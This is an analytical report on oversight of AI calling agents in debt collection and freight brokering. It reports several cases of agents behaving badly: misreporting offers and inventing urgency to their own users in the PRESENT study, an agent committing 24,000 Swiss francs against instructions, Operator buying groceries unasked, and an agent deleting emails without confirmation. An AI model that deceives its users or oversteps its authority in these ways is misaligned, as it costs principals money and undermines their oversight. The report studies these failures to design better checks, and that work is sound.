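*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversational AI is more persuasive than skilled people with strong incentives to persuade. This gives some reason to expect newer agents to do better than the Chinese lender's AI, but a borrower may agree to pay just to end the call and then not pay. *Everyone is unique* (2026), which simulates debtors with different habits, uses the term "false compliance" for accepting a request to pay with no real plan to do so. A lender should therefore judge an agent by the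 money it collects, since counting promises would reward it for getting empty ones.

AI could also help without making the calls. *Can AI help people assess the trustworthiness of promises?* (Huang and Schmacker, 2024) is a registered trial with a collection agency in the Philippines, in which software warns human collectors when a promise is likely to fail so that they can renegotiate before the deadline. Huang and Schmacker planned to include 900 to 1,000 collectors but have not posted results.

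### A settled debt that the agent kept pursuing

Futurism, summarizing a Wired report, describes a call from "Eve", a voice agent used by the US collection company ProCollect. Eve phoned a man identified as Ben about a $266 dispute with a former landlord and asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer. Ben had already settled the dispute. When Eve refused to connect him to a person, he tested its limits and eventually drew it into an absurd role-play about a giantess. After a few minutes of this, he reached an employee, who confirmed that he owed nothing.

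Eve missed that the debt had been settled. The employee could confirm the settlement, so ProCollect had access to the information, but the published account does not establish whether Eve's file lacked it or Eve did not check. Asking Ben "Do you agree that you owe this?" before asking how he wanted to pay would have given him a chance to object. Reading the amount back would not have helped, because the company was wrong that he owed anything.

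Two escalation rules were missing or did not work. One should have transferred the call if the debtor asked for a person, and the other if the debtor said the debt was settled. Ben had also expected a question about repayment terms to get him transferred, but the call reached an employee only after the conversation had become ridiculous.

A collector cannot believe everyone who claims to have paid, but it can stop asking for money while someone checks. If a handover costs $6, as in the Dallas example, and wrongly pursuing a settled debt costs $100 in complaints and staff time, checking is worthwhile when more than 6% of such claims are true. When borrowers said they had paid, the Chinese lender's script had the caller quote the balance, promise to check the records and refer them to the app. That would have been better than Eve's response, although it still left the borrower without a person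 to talk to.

Errors in debt records are common enough to make this rule important. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 California debt cases that ended in default judgments, which courts issue when the defendant does not respond. The audit found defects that required an amendment in 32% of the cases. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and in 4% it should not have given judgment. These rates may differ for debts that collectors pursue only by phone, but AI callers can repeat such errors at scale. Altur, which supplies AI callers, makes over 2.5 million debt calls a month, according to Futurism. If one in a hundred concerned a debt the person did not owe, that would be over 25,000 calls a month.

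Restricting what an agent can say would have prevented the role-play but not necessarily the mistaken demand. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai collection agent that can speak only sentences its client has approved. When an approved sentence contains an amount, the software fills it in from its own records, so if those records still show $266, the agent will ask for $266. Ordinary code can also block a tool, such as the one that reads an account, until the person has confirmed his name. After training on 297 artificial procedures, the agent passed 40 of 43 scripted scenarios under procedures it had not seen, up from 15. The researchers, who work for the Bangkok company Amity, did not measure repayments.

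### How people respond to AI collectors

A survey experiment found only small differences between human and AI debt collectors in most respects, although Ben's call suggests that people would much rather deal with a human. In the experiment, reported in *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), 3,514 people recruited for a study of eleven European countries read the script of a phone call with either a human or an AI assistant. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a collection company that promotes its own AI for communicating with debtors.

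| Readers' response | Human assistant | AI assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The process was fair | 90% | 87% |
| They trusted the information | 85% | 84% |
| They would do something in return, such as write a review | 72% | 69% |
| The call was efficient | 89% | 91% |
| They felt understood and treated with empathy | 79% | 75% |
| They felt judged | 19% | 11% |

These are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for age, gender and country. The difference in trust was not statistically significant. The largest difference was in feeling judged, and it grew with age.

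The two scripts differed in hold time as well as in whether the assistant was human or AI. According to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*, the customer waited 10 minutes to reach the human but only 10 seconds to reach the AI. That could have made the AI seem more efficient, and may have affected other answers. In both scripts, the customer phoned the agency himself to ask for instalments on a pair of headphones, and the call ended in an agreement. The scripts therefore did not show readers a call in which an agent phones about a disputed debt, or refuses to let the customer speak to a person.

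The lower sense of judgment may help explain what Choi and colleagues observed. A borrower who feels less ashamed in front of a machine may find the call easier to bear and the promise easier to break. If so, the feature consumers liked most about the AI also cost the lender money. This is a guess, because Goetze and colleagues did not follow real borrowers to see whether they paid.

### A protected consumer and a promise from the other side

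Unlike a freight dispatcher, who can reject an offer and call another broker, a borrower cannot choose a different collector. This is one reason the law restricts what collectors may say and how often they may call. In addition to the rules on consent and on disclosing that a caller is an AI, US rules presume harassment when a debt collector calls more than seven times in seven days about a debt. On day 2, the Chinese lender's AI called each borrower 4.75 times on average, and its human callers called 6.12 times. A US collector calling at either rate would exceed seven calls on the second day.

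A caller can also break the law by overlooking who has answered the phone. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues explain that in Thailand, a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only where to contact the debtor and may not reveal the debt. In one of the Chinese lender's sample scripts, the AI told a borrower's sister about his overdue bill and asked her to pass on the message. Following that script would be illegal in Thailand, so a company has to check the rules it gives an agent as well as whether the agent obeys them.

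Companies need some escalation rules that the law does not supply. If a US debtor disputes a debt in writing within 30 days of the collector's notice, the collector must stop collecting until it has verified the debt. Saying "I've already settled this" on the phone does not trigger that pause, so the company has to instruct its AI agent to stop and bring in a person when a debtor says this.

When a freight broker and a carrier agree on a rate, their promises create the obligation. But a borrower usually owes the money already, so his promise to pay by this evening adds little that a court would enforce. Its value to the lender depends mostly on the borrower's willingness to keep it, which the company cannot ensure with a price limit or an approval screen.

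The agent can still make wrong commitments of its own, whether it threatens borrowers or offers them concessions. US law forbids collectors to threaten action that they cannot legally take or do not intend to take. One of the Chinese lender's scripts told borrowers that they would pay no late fees for that day, which was true only if the billing system stopped charging them.

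## Human approval during a negotiation

When an agent is allowed to agree to terms without human approval, its principal may learn of the deal too late to prevent it. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how this happened to Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco. One evening in January 2026, he asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent texted people connected with the event and, after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, got the slot. Against Heyneman's instructions, it had also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

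Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend.

Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent software, recommends letting an agent draft any number of emails but not send any without checking first. He also told CBS News (*AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*) that problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. For example, "get me a slot" and "don't spend anything" conflict if the only available slot costs money.

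Heyneman's agent could have left its reply as a draft until morning, but a voice agent has a dispatcher waiting on the line. Its company therefore has to decide when a person approves the deal and what that person sees when approving it.

### Negotiating with a user to consult

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents negotiate when the person they represent is involved. In the experiment, called PRESENT, pairs of agents played 11,200 negotiation games in writing. It used eight models and seven scenarios, such as selling a used car, agreeing an engineer's hourly rate and dividing camping supplies.

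In half the games, both agents worked alone from a written description of what their users wanted. In the other half, one agent had a user it could talk to. This user, played by another language model, gave instructions at the start, answered the agent's questions and had to approve any deal before it became final. The user could not see the messages between the two agents.

Pan and colleagues also ran two versions with a less active user. In one, the user answered every message with something like "I'll leave it to you". In the other, the user gave proper instructions at the start and was passive after that.

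| The user's part | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the counterparty | Misconduct towards the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No user | – | 2.6% | Not possible |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Instructions at the start only | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

An active user raised the payout by 13.7% on average, and giving only opening instructions produced about half that increase. A passive user made no significant difference.

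The gain was 36% in a simple sale and 26% when the agents split $100, but there was no significant gain in the two games where they divided several kinds of goods. Haggling over a freight rate is most like the simple sale. If the carrier also offers a lower rate in return for a later loading time, the negotiation is more like dividing goods, and a broker can expect less benefit from having an employee advise the agent.

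Agents with an active user usually opened with more ambitious offers and conceded in smaller steps. They made 5.0 offers per game instead of 2.9, which matters little in writing but would make a phone call longer. The other side's agent never had a user in these games. When two sides haggle only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the advantage might shrink if both had active users.

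Suppose the Dallas agent would normally settle $150 below the broker's maximum. If the result carried over to phone calls, an active user would be worth about $20 on that load, and opening instructions would be worth about $10. The instructions still look like the better choice, because an employee can give them in a minute or two without keeping a dispatcher waiting.

In further tests by Pan and colleagues on some of the models and games, the user's advice helped about as much when the agent already had the user's preferences in writing. The agents therefore seem to have benefited from advice on how to bargain rather than from learning what the user wanted. In one game, for instance, the user told the agent to open with a strong but negotiable proposal and to concede water before food or firewood. A broker may be able to write similar advice into the agent's standing instructions instead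 of giving it before each call, although Pan and colleagues did not test whether written advice works as well.

### What the agents said to each side

Pan and colleagues used a language model to search the conversations for misconduct, defined as false statements, invented urgency and offers outside the scope of the negotiation. They chose the model whose results best matched one researcher's labels, but those labels covered only 20 negotiations.

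Misconduct towards the counterparty roughly doubled when the user was active, from 2.6% to 5.5% of games. Most of it was false statements about the negotiation. One agent said the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. The category closest to a wrong commitment is an offer outside the agreed scope, such as an engineer's agent proposing a lower rate in exchange for guaranteed follow-on work. Such offers rose only from 0.7% to 1.1%, which may be chance, so the doubling is weak evidence that agents promise more than they should when a user is involved.

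Agents with a user also presented a preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17% of games compared with 3% for agents without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Pan and colleagues did not count this as misconduct because it can be a legitimate tactic, but it can still lose a deal. If the broker's target is $1,800 and the agent tells the dispatcher that it cannot pay more, the dispatcher may hang up, even though the broker would have paid the $1,915 she wanted.

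Agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. They misreported the negotiation in 13% of games, claimed to have done something they had not done in 3.3%, and invented urgency in 2.5%, with some games including more than one of these. The overall rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a broker can't infer much from the average about a particular agent they might buy.

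This misconduct did not get the agents better deals. It also occurred when the user was passive. In one such game, the agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, but instead accepted the other side's proposal and then blamed "the system".

### A $48 offer reported as $52

The most common kind of misconduct towards users, giving them false information, also does the most to undermine approval. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an agent told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Suppose the user is selling and wants at least $50. She reads "$52", says yes and sells for $48. Her decision would have been right if the message had been true, and a second approver who read the same message would have made the same mistake.

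The users in PRESENT had some protection against this. When an agent asked for consent, the software attached the terms on record to the request. In one game, an agent had told its user she would get two hats and a ball, but the proposal gave her only the hats. The attached terms showed no ball, and she refused. By then the agent had noticed its mistake, but it told her the system was asking it to confirm a different deal.

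Accurately recorded terms don't show whether a better deal was available. In another game, a user told the agent to offer $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 without offering $42, then told the user that the other side had "held firm". The recorded price was correct, but the user approved it because of the false explanation.

When Pan and colleagues removed the consent step in some of the games, misconduct towards users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, and the gain in payout hardly changed. An agent that never asks for consent has one less occasion to misreport a deal, but the user also loses the chance to refuse it, so this result is not a good reason to abolish approval. A company can keep the step and have ordinary code write the approval request from the recorded terms, so that the approver doesn't depend on the agent's wording.

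Letting users read the full transcript of the negotiation did not make the agents more honest, and the misconduct rate was 13.9%. That rate includes false reports that users noticed, so it does not show how many bad deals the transcript could prevent.

On the phone, the recorded terms may themselves be wrong. The agents in PRESENT submitted every offer as structured data, so the software always had the correct figure. In the Dallas call, both the record and the agent's summary would show $1,950, so the request should also include the audio of the dispatcher stating her price.

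An approver also needs to know how much time she has. One agent in PRESENT told its user that it would finalise the deal unless she objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. An employee who knows that a dispatcher is on the line could easily believe this. The software can display the actual waiting time and treat silence as a refusal.

### Approving a plan before the agent dials

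Some consumer services ask for approval before the call begins. *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) describes Hai Call, a service in testing that phones restaurants, clinics and other businesses. It shows the user a plan and dials only after she approves it. During the call, it identifies itself as an AI and never agrees to charges or purchases, and afterwards it sends her a report. Foroudian considers the service less suitable for calls that involve contracts or real-time negotiation.

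Google's assistant Gemini can make similar calls. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced in November that Gemini's errand-running feature, Tasks, had become free in six countries. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) reports that Tasks can phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. When customers request appointments through Search or Maps, Google confirms details such as the time and type of service before it calls the business.

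Approving a plan adds no delay to the call itself and can prevent some missed details. If the plan for the Dallas call lists the questions the agent will ask, an employee can see that the trailer length is missing and add it. She can also remove a promise before the dispatcher hears it, but only if it is in the plan. No plan would have contained "We can do nineteen fifty", because the agent said it in response to a price it had misheard.

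A plan restricts the agent only if the agent follows it. Heyneman gave his agent instructions before it contacted anyone, and the agent broke them. Hai Call's ban on charges is much easier to enforce than a plan for a whole negotiation, though it may not cover every cost. An agent that books a clinic appointment could also be accepting the clinic's fee for missed appointments, even if neither side mentions it.

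*Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026) retells an example from Google in which a user asked for a car service early on a Friday. Gemini phoned two dealerships at once and booked an appointment in under five minutes. The user had settled the important terms in advance, and a wrong appointment is usually easy to cancel. In a freight negotiation, more has to be settled during the call.

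If the agent mishears something, the report after the call may not show the error. Hai Call keeps a transcript but no audio, so a user who suspects a number is wrong has no recording to check it against.

### Monitoring the call

In September 2026 Google released another calling feature, Call for Me, as an experiment for some US owners of its Pixel 11 phone. The Indian Express' *Google's Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you* reports that the user can follow a live transcript and take over at any time, and that Gemini needs approval to share personal information. The feature can also ask for service quotes, according to *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026). Finance.ua's *Google розширює Gemini для дзвінків до магазинів і ресторанів*, citing CNET, reports that the feature makes no payments and that the user has to follow the transcript or join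 the call if a booking requires sensitive data.

A supervisor who monitors a call usually cannot prevent a mistaken sentence, but she can correct it after it is spoken. In the Dallas call, the supervisor could say, "Sorry, I have to correct that. You asked for nineteen fifteen." The correction is much easier to make before the call ends than an hour later, when the dispatcher has planned her day around the higher price.

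A live transcript like Gemini's would not be enough, because it would show "1950" both times. If she listens to the call instead, she can also hear that the driver can't load before ten, but she has to see the booking form too to know that the agent left the time out.

Google had people supervise its earlier calling system, Duplex, which booked restaurant tables and hair appointments. Leviathan and Matias, who worked on Duplex, wrote in *Google Duplex* (2018) that operators monitored calls while the system was learning a new kind of task and could influence what it did. Duplex could also pass a call to an operator when it detected that it could not finish. A year later, Google told the New York Times that people had started about 25% of the calls themselves and stepped in during about 15% of the rest. People were therefore involved in about 36% of calls, although these bookings were far simpler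 than negotiating a freight rate.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* that Duplex used to need separately trained dialogue models for each kind of call. Google has since built Duplex into Tasks, where it runs on Gemini 4 models. Newer models probably need less human help, but the Duplex figures show that a service can sound fully automated while employing many people.

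Monitoring takes up the supervisor's time, though it does not delay the dispatcher. Listening to 1,000 four-minute calls would take 67 hours, compared with 10 hours if employees instead took over 5% of the calls for 12 minutes each. One person also cannot follow an agent that is talking to ten carriers at once, so a broker that wants live monitoring has to give up most of the benefit of parallel calls. Live monitoring makes more sense for new agents, new kinds of load and the few calls where a mistake would be very expensive.

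### Provisional deals

An agent can negotiate a price but leave the final decision to a person. It might say, "I can take nineteen fifteen to our office for approval. Can you hold for half a minute?" The dispatcher then knows she does not have a deal yet, which may matter if the two sides later disagree about whether the terms were binding.

Autocalls, which sells AI calling software, lets a company pause a calling workflow until a supervisor approves the next step, such as a high-value offer. The software can also send the supervisor a link so she can decide without holding up the rest of the work.

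The cost of an approval depends mostly on how long the dispatcher waits. If a half-minute wait loses one truck in 50 and replacing a truck costs $100, each approval costs $2 in lost trucks and 25 cents of the employee's time. If the employee reliably catches the error, asking her is worthwhile when the risk of a $300 mistake is above 0.75%, or when the risk of a $35 mistake is above about 6%. If she takes an hour to answer, far more carriers will have found another load, and the check may cost more than the errors it prevents.

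A provisional deal can prevent wrong commitments because the agent has promised only to ask for approval. It can also prevent some missed details, since the employee can see an empty field and ask the dispatcher for the missing information.

| When a person acts | Missed details | Wrong commitments | Delay for the dispatcher | Can she act before a sentence is spoken? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
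| Before dialling | Can add questions but cannot catch mishearing | Can forbid promises she anticipates | None | Only if the plan includes it |
| While listening | Can catch mishearing if she has the audio and the booking form | Can correct them immediately | None unless she interrupts | Usually not |
| Before confirming a provisional deal | Can catch empty fields, and mishearing if she has the audio | Can refuse before the company commits itself | From seconds to hours | No, but the agent has only promised to ask |

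If the employee often responds to a provisional deal with a lower price, the carriers' dispatchers may start to treat the agent's price as the first round and ask for more at the start. A broker can avoid this by having the employee confirm or reject the deal without reopening the price, except to correct a mistake.

The approval step also has to work every time. OpenAI's web agent Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before buying anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, it reportedly spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery for a user who had asked it only to compare prices. OpenAI acknowledged the failure.

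A requirement to ask for approval is especially likely to fail if it exists only in the agent's instructions. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her emails without asking, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction.

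It would be a mistake for a broker to test its agent only on short practice calls and then use it for long negotiations. Ordinary code can block the booking until an employee approves it, but the agent might still tell the dispatcher "You're all set" without mentioning that the booking needs approval.

### People who approve too readily or stop paying attention

All three methods rely on a person to notice errors that may be rare. The clearest evidence on how well people do this comes from other kinds of work. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. A supervisor listening to routine freight calls has a more varied task, but may also hear dozens of calls without a mistake.

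People also check less carefully when they expect a machine to warn them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to most events but missed six. These students noticed 59% of those six, compared with 97% for students without the aid. An approval screen with a green tick beside "below maximum" could have a similar effect.

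Frequent requests for approval can also teach people to dismiss them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode 49–96% of warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable. But a doctor in the habit of clicking past warnings may also click past an important one. Similarly, if 98 of every 100 bookings are correct, an employee who approves them all will rarely be wrong and may see no reason to change.

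This employee is much like the passive user in PRESENT, whose involvement did not improve the deals. Having her approve bookings may be worse than having no approver if the company assumes that she has checked each one and therefore reviews fewer calls afterwards.

Making the agent more accurate does not solve the problem, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one in 100 did, they missed 30%.

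A company can measure how well an employee catches errors by mixing a few bookings with deliberate errors into the approval queue and counting how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into their scans. If a broker adds 50 such bookings over a month and the employee approves 20 of them, she misses about 40% of errors of that kind. The software must stop these bookings from reaching a carrier. Some should have a call recording that contradicts the written price, because otherwise the test covers only errors that are visible on the screen.

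The broker can also send the employee fewer bookings. If she sees only bookings with unusual prices, expensive cargo or promises that no tool call supports, a larger share of them will contain an error, and she will have more time for each. She would not see the Dallas booking, because $1,950 is an ordinary price for that load.

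## Finding errors after the call

Nobody questioned the Dallas booking during the call, but the broker can still find mistakes in it by reviewing the call afterwards. Manual review is slow. Evaluators in contact centres typically audit fewer than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026). A language model can score every call, but it may miss the most expensive errors.

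### How people and language models scored the same calls

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three trained annotators and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, score 242 customer-service conversations. The researchers work for Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. The 120 retail conversations were mostly about returns, exchanges and cancellations, and the 122 telecom ones were about problems such as lost service. The scoring rules come from *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), a benchmark with simulated customers.

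The annotators read the voice and text versions of the conversation alongside a version showing how it should have gone. They marked recognition errors in red and counted the turns the agent took to recover. A case took them roughly 24 to 36 minutes.

The table shows the average scores. The human figures come from one of the three annotators.

| What the score measures | Telecom: person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
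| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical values that are correct, such as order numbers, amounts and dates | 84% | 48% | 49% | 47% | 38% | 44% |
| Irreversible actions that the customer confirmed first | 99% | 20% | 19% | 69% | 51% | 43% |
| Required confirmations that the agent requested | 86% | 19% | 20% | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| Necessary clarifications that the agent requested | 100% | 93% | 100% | 84% | 97% | 99% |
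| Requested clarifications that were necessary | 42% | 15% | 14% | 44% | 78% | 38% |
| Calls with a recognition error that still reached the goal | 5% | 27% | 32% | 24% | 51% | 46% |
| Errors of any kind that the agent repaired | 28% | 26% | 14% | 27% | 5% | 8% |
| Turns needed to repair an error | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Fewest possible turns as a share of actual turns | 88% | 96% | 99% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
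| Customer's repetitions and corrections | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Two further scores compared voice with text and hardly varied, so Singh and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

The models' ratings were close to the annotator's on how efficiently the agents used their turns and whether they asked the necessary questions. The ratings differed most on whether the customer had confirmed irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, beforehand. In the telecom calls, the annotator judged that the customer had confirmed 99% of these actions, while the models' figure was about 20%.

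People were more lenient about safety than the models were, since they gave higher scores and Singh and colleagues define a higher score as a safer agent. The paper nevertheless concludes that people are stricter. The other two annotators also gave high scores. The models' scores may be lower partly because they sometimes penalised an agent for correctly transferring a customer with a locked SIM card to a person. If a broker had an employee check every action that GPT-4.1 considered unconfirmed, the employee would check about 80 out of 100 actions, although the annotator objected to only one.

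The models overestimated how often calls recovered from mishearing, which matters more for missed details. According to the annotator, 5% of telecom calls with a recognition error still reached the customer's goal, but the models counted five or six times as many. Both models also reported fewer than one turn per repair in the telecom calls, which is impossible because a repair takes at least one.

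The human scores have problems too. In one set of telecom calls, the three annotators counted averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns per repair. One annotator gave all three versions of the agent identical retail scores, and a few human scores for proportions exceed 100%.

All of these figures are averages, and Singh and colleagues did not compare the scores call by call. Two reviewers who each find errors in 5 of 100 calls have the same average even if they flagged no calls in common, so a broker cannot tell from the averages which bookings to repair.

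Singh and colleagues recommend using models for a first pass and people to check safety and recovery. They also suggest a separate correction factor for each score, clearer scoring rules where the annotators disagreed, and different or combined models for different scores. They consider correction factors well supported in retail, where the correlation between human and model scores across the ten measures was above 0.9. But much of that correlation comes from the number of turns per repair, the only score with values well above 1. Without it, their published averages give correlations of about 0.7 for GPT-4.1 and 0.76 for GPT-5. A correction factor also leaves the order of the calls unchanged, so a bad call that the model scored highly would still rank high.

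### Errors in names and numbers

In these conversations, speech recognition failed mainly on names, order numbers, phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses. Some customers gave a phone number in exactly the format the agent had requested and still had to repeat it. Spelling out a name did not always help.

Other tests show the same pattern. *OSynth* (2026) examined meeting transcripts and found that names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the errors. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech recognisers on 300 recordings of people reading workplace messages aloud. Each recording contained about five values that had to be exactly right, and the best recognisers got at least one of them wrong in 31% of recordings. Across all recognisers, amounts, dates and other numeric values were correct 94% of the time, but the median recogniser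 got only 55% of postal addresses and 63% of email addresses right.

The usual measure of transcript quality, the share of words that are wrong, hides these errors. The system with the fewest wrong words in Baumgartner and colleagues' test ranked twelfth for exact values. Names and numbers make up too few of the words to affect this measure much. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, only 183 of 10,776 words were names. The recogniser that had the most trouble with names got them right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this raised its overall error rate by only about 0.2 points. On quiet recordings, no system was clearly worse at names than at other words.

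A language model that reads only the transcript of the Dallas call cannot tell that "1950" is wrong. Models can find such errors when they also have the correct text, but a broker has no correct transcript to provide. In *Beyond WER* (2026), a model that compared faulty transcripts with correct ones scored 93% at identifying errors in names, on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms.

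### Separate checks on the record, the reasoning and the voice

*EVA-Bench*, the test of 12 voice agents by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, shows why a single check is not enough. It scores accuracy in three ways:

- **Task completion** compares the final database with the one that a correct call would have produced.
- **Faithfulness** is a language model's judgment of whether the agent kept to its instructions, the company's policies, the data from its tools and what the caller said.
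- **Speech fidelity** is the judgment of a model that listens to the agent's audio and checks whether it says what the agent meant to say, especially names, codes and amounts.

For a cascade, the faithfulness check uses the transcript that the agent's own language model received. The Dallas agent would therefore pass this check on price, because it acted consistently with "1950". It would also pass the speech check, because it clearly said "nineteen fifty". It would fail only on task completion, since the test's designers would know the correct price was $1,915.

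A speech-to-speech agent would also fail on faithfulness, because the test compares the agent's behaviour with what the caller meant to say. A broker could not run this check on real calls, since it doesn't have the dispatcher's words in writing.

A reviewer who checks only the database can also miss mistakes in the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the correct database in 74% of calls but averaged 0.36 out of 1 for faithfulness. A cascade built on GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks (61%) but scored 0.75 for faithfulness. Across all the agents, 61% of conversations contained at least one policy violation, such as changing a record without the caller's permission.

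EVA-Bench compared human and model scores for individual conversations, which Singh and colleagues did not do. Agreement between the models and two linguists was 0.78 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The linguists agreed with each other about as much. For faithfulness, the linguists saw the models' assessments before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. They judged speech from the audio alone, and agreement was 0.78.

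A company can give its automated check better evidence by transcribing the recording again with different software. No dispatcher is waiting after the call, so the software can process the whole file before it produces any text. Six of the recognisers in VoiceCodeBench had both a live version and a version for finished recordings. All six got more values right with the version for finished recordings, although Baumgartner and colleagues caution that the versions may differ in other ways. If the new transcript has "1915" and the booking has $1,950, someone should listen to that sentence in the recording.

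Adding more judges is less useful here than in content moderation, where *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that a majority vote of three models was more accurate than a single model. If all three models read "1950", they will agree on the wrong price.

### Which records to compare

Different errors appear in different comparisons, and some comparisons become possible only after the freight has arrived.

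| Comparison | What it can reveal | Example | When it is possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording and booking | Misheard or omitted details | She asked for $1,915 and a ten o'clock start, but the booking has $1,950 and 8 a.m. | Minutes after the call |
| Transcript and tool calls | Claims and promises with no action behind them | The agent promised a call from a manager but created no task | Minutes after the call |
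| Transcript and company rules or data | Terms the company did not authorise or cannot carry out | The agent promised Saturday unloading at a closed warehouse | Minutes after the call |
| Customer's order and booking | Questions the agent never asked | The order requires a 53-foot trailer, but the booking has no length | Minutes after the call |
| Booking and written confirmation | Errors in preparing the document | The booking has $1,915 and the confirmation $1,951 | When the confirmation goes out |
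| Confirmation and invoice | Charges that the two sides understood differently | The carrier adds a $150 lumper fee | Often weeks later |

Comparing the Dallas invoice with the confirmation would not reveal the wrong price, because the carrier will bill the $1,950 it was promised. If nobody listens to the recording, the broker will probably never find the error. The dispatcher won't complain about being paid too much, so a company that counts only complaints will find mainly the errors that hurt the other side. Read-backs have the same bias.

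Some errors do harm before anyone can make these comparisons. A dispatcher may turn down another load as soon as she hears the agent say "nineteen fifty". If an agent tells a borrower's sister about his debt, a later review can't undo the disclosure. If an agent tells a carrier the most it is allowed to pay, the carrier can use that figure in the next negotiation.

For other errors, the deadline depends on the deal. An overnight review is soon enough for a truck that loads on Thursday, but not for one that loads two hours after the call, so the broker should sort its review queue by pickup time. It should also put calls with early-deadline promises near the top, since a manager can still phone the dispatcher today if someone finds the promise by three o'clock.

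### How many calls to check

If 1% of calls contain an error, a reviewer who listens to 300 random calls has about a 95% chance of hearing at least one error, because the chance that all 300 are error-free is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. If the error rate is 0.1%, she would need to listen to about 3,000 calls for the same chance.

This assumes she recognises every error she hears. If she misses 40% of them, as the employee with the planted bookings did, she needs about 500 calls instead of 300.

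Even a sample that contains errors gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. Three errors in 300 calls are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3%. Reviewing a sample also corrects few errors. If the broker handles 20,000 calls a month and 200 of them contain an error, a reviewer who checks 300 calls will find about three of those errors and miss the rest.

Random sampling works worst for rare, expensive errors. Suppose 2% of the broker's calls are about refrigerated loads, and the agent gets the temperature wrong in one out of every 1,000 of those calls. A random sample of 300 calls would include about six about refrigerated loads, so the chance of finding a wrong temperature is about 0.6%.

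The broker could instead have someone check all 400 refrigerated calls each month. At four minutes a call and $30 an hour, this would cost $800. An average month has 0.4 wrong temperatures, each costing about $36,000, so the review would save around $14,400 a month if the reviewer catches the errors before pickup. Listening only to the sentence with the temperature would cost less.

The value of a review therefore depends on the loss it can still prevent, not on the freight charge. Listening to one call costs $2. If the dispatcher would give back the $35, listening for a price error is worthwhile when the risk of one is above about 6%. Listening for a temperature error is worthwhile even if only one call in 18,000 contains one. The broker can find more errors per call reviewed by choosing calls where two transcripts disagree on a value, the agent made a promise without a tool call, or the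 line was bad.

The broker still needs to check some calls at random, because the selected ones show only how often the agent fails when the broker already expects trouble. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate every case and people rate a planned subsample, then using the human ratings to correct the model's. Suppose a model flags 400 of the 20,000 calls. People check 100 flagged calls and find errors in 40, then check 300 unflagged calls and find errors in three. Applying those rates to all the calls gives an estimated 160 errors among the flagged calls and 196 among the other 19,600. The model's count of 400 is close to the estimated total of 356, but more than half of the estimated errors are in calls the model did not flag.

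### Correcting a term with the counterparty

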